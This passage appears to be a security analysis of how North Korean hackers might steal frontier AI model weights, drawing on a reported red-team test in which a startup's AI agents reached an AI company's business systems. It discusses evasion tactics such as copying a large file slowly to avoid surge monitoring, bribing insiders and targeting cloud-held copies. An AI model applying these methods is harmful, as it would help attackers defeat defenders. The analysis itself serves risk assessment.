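In October 2026 a small security company, Cathedral, showed how easily outsiders could get into an AI company's peripheral systems. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral only months earlier, and that its AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software. The agents were working under a programme that lets outside researchers look for weaknesses.

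According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including discussions of Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems but said they never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the national security significance and of not disclosing all its tests, while Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

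Anthropic's account is encouraging about the security of its weights. The company had apparently separated them from the systems that Cathedral entered, and it noticed the intruder far faster than the robbed banks noticed theirs. But Cathedral's agents may not have been trying to hide, and nobody has publicly tested how far a patient intruder could get from the same starting point.

The data they reached would have been especially useful to North Korean hackers, who kept what they had learned from a first intrusion at Binance after staff shut it down. Anyone who had read a company's salary records and job offers could make such an approach far more convincing. The internal messages might also be worth stealing for their own sake because, as RAND notes, a few lines of code or a brief conversation can convey a valuable insight.

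A small startup with AI agents is far below OC5. Its test suggests that hackers at OC3 could reach a leading AI company's outer systems and steal information that would help with a second attempt, but it does not show whether they could reach the weights.

### Why stealing weights differs from robbing Binance

The Binance thieves only had to send short instructions to a service built to sign transfers. An AI company has no comparable service that sends its weights to strangers. Someone stealing weights has to find a copy, gain read access and move the whole file out.

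Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that frontier models already took up terabytes, and they expected the size to make theft easier to notice or prevent. Size helps defenders, but it is not decisive. A two-terabyte file would take about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit a second. A thief who copied it over 155 days, the average time the bank thieves spent inside a network, would need to send only about 13 gigabytes a day. The documents taken from the South Korean military were about an eighth the size of such a file. A company that limits what can leave the machines holding its weights has a good chance of catching the copying, but one that only watches for sudden surges might miss a thief who copies slowly.

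An exchange theft can also succeed in part. The Binance thieves still kept a large sum after issuers froze nearly half of what they stole, but half of a model's weights would be almost useless.

Some differences between stealing weights and stealing cryptocurrency favour the thief. The owner of stolen coins notices within days at most, but a company whose weights are copied still has the originals, so it might not learn of the theft for years, if ever. The copy also can't be frozen, as stolen coins sometimes can.

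Stolen weights are also harder to use than stolen bitcoin. A bitcoin is worth the same to anyone who holds its key, even if a launderer takes a share. Weights are useful only when run on powerful processors, which sanctions and export controls make hard for North Korea to buy. The cost of running them is a smaller obstacle. RAND estimated in 2024 that a million dollars of computing would produce about 150 billion words, although newer models may cost more to run. North Korea could rent processors abroad, but it would have to put the stolen model on someone else's machines. Selling the weights would be simpler, if a buyer trusted the seller.

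Hackers who fail at one cryptocurrency exchange, such as Binance, can try others until they find a gap, but only a few companies have frontier weights. However, cloud providers also hold copies on the servers where they run the models, and Nevo and colleagues estimate that an OC4 operation has a better than 80 percent chance of exploiting a less secure copy of sensitive data at an ordinary company.

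### The strongest replies

North Korea is unlikely to mount a real OC5 operation before 2030, but has a fair chance of doing so by 2040. Someone who argues from the trend can say that sceptics always underestimate the country, since specialists called its code unsophisticated in 2013 and thirteen years later its hackers carried out the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. But the abilities that separate OC5 from OC4 are mostly missing from that trend, and neither money nor AI supplies many of them quickly. For example, getting better at job interviews would not place an agent inside an American data centre.

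North Korea might be able to steal frontier weights without reaching OC5, because an insider can get round much of the security that makes OC5 necessary. RAND puts insiders in OC3 and estimates that an OC3 operation has a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting help through bribery at an average technology company. One percent of what the Binance thieves still held in late November would pay for a bribe of more than $20 million. Some of the most capable models of their time have already leaked without any state operation. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral leaked in 2024, both after the developer had given copies to outsiders.

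The sceptic can answer that a frontier company is not an average one. If it really requires several people to approve any access to its weights, bribing one employee is not enough, and each additional employee approached might report it. This is a strong answer if the company applies the rule to every copy, including those its cloud providers hold. But Binance had strong protection for its keys and still lost billions, so a rule on paper should not be very reassuring.
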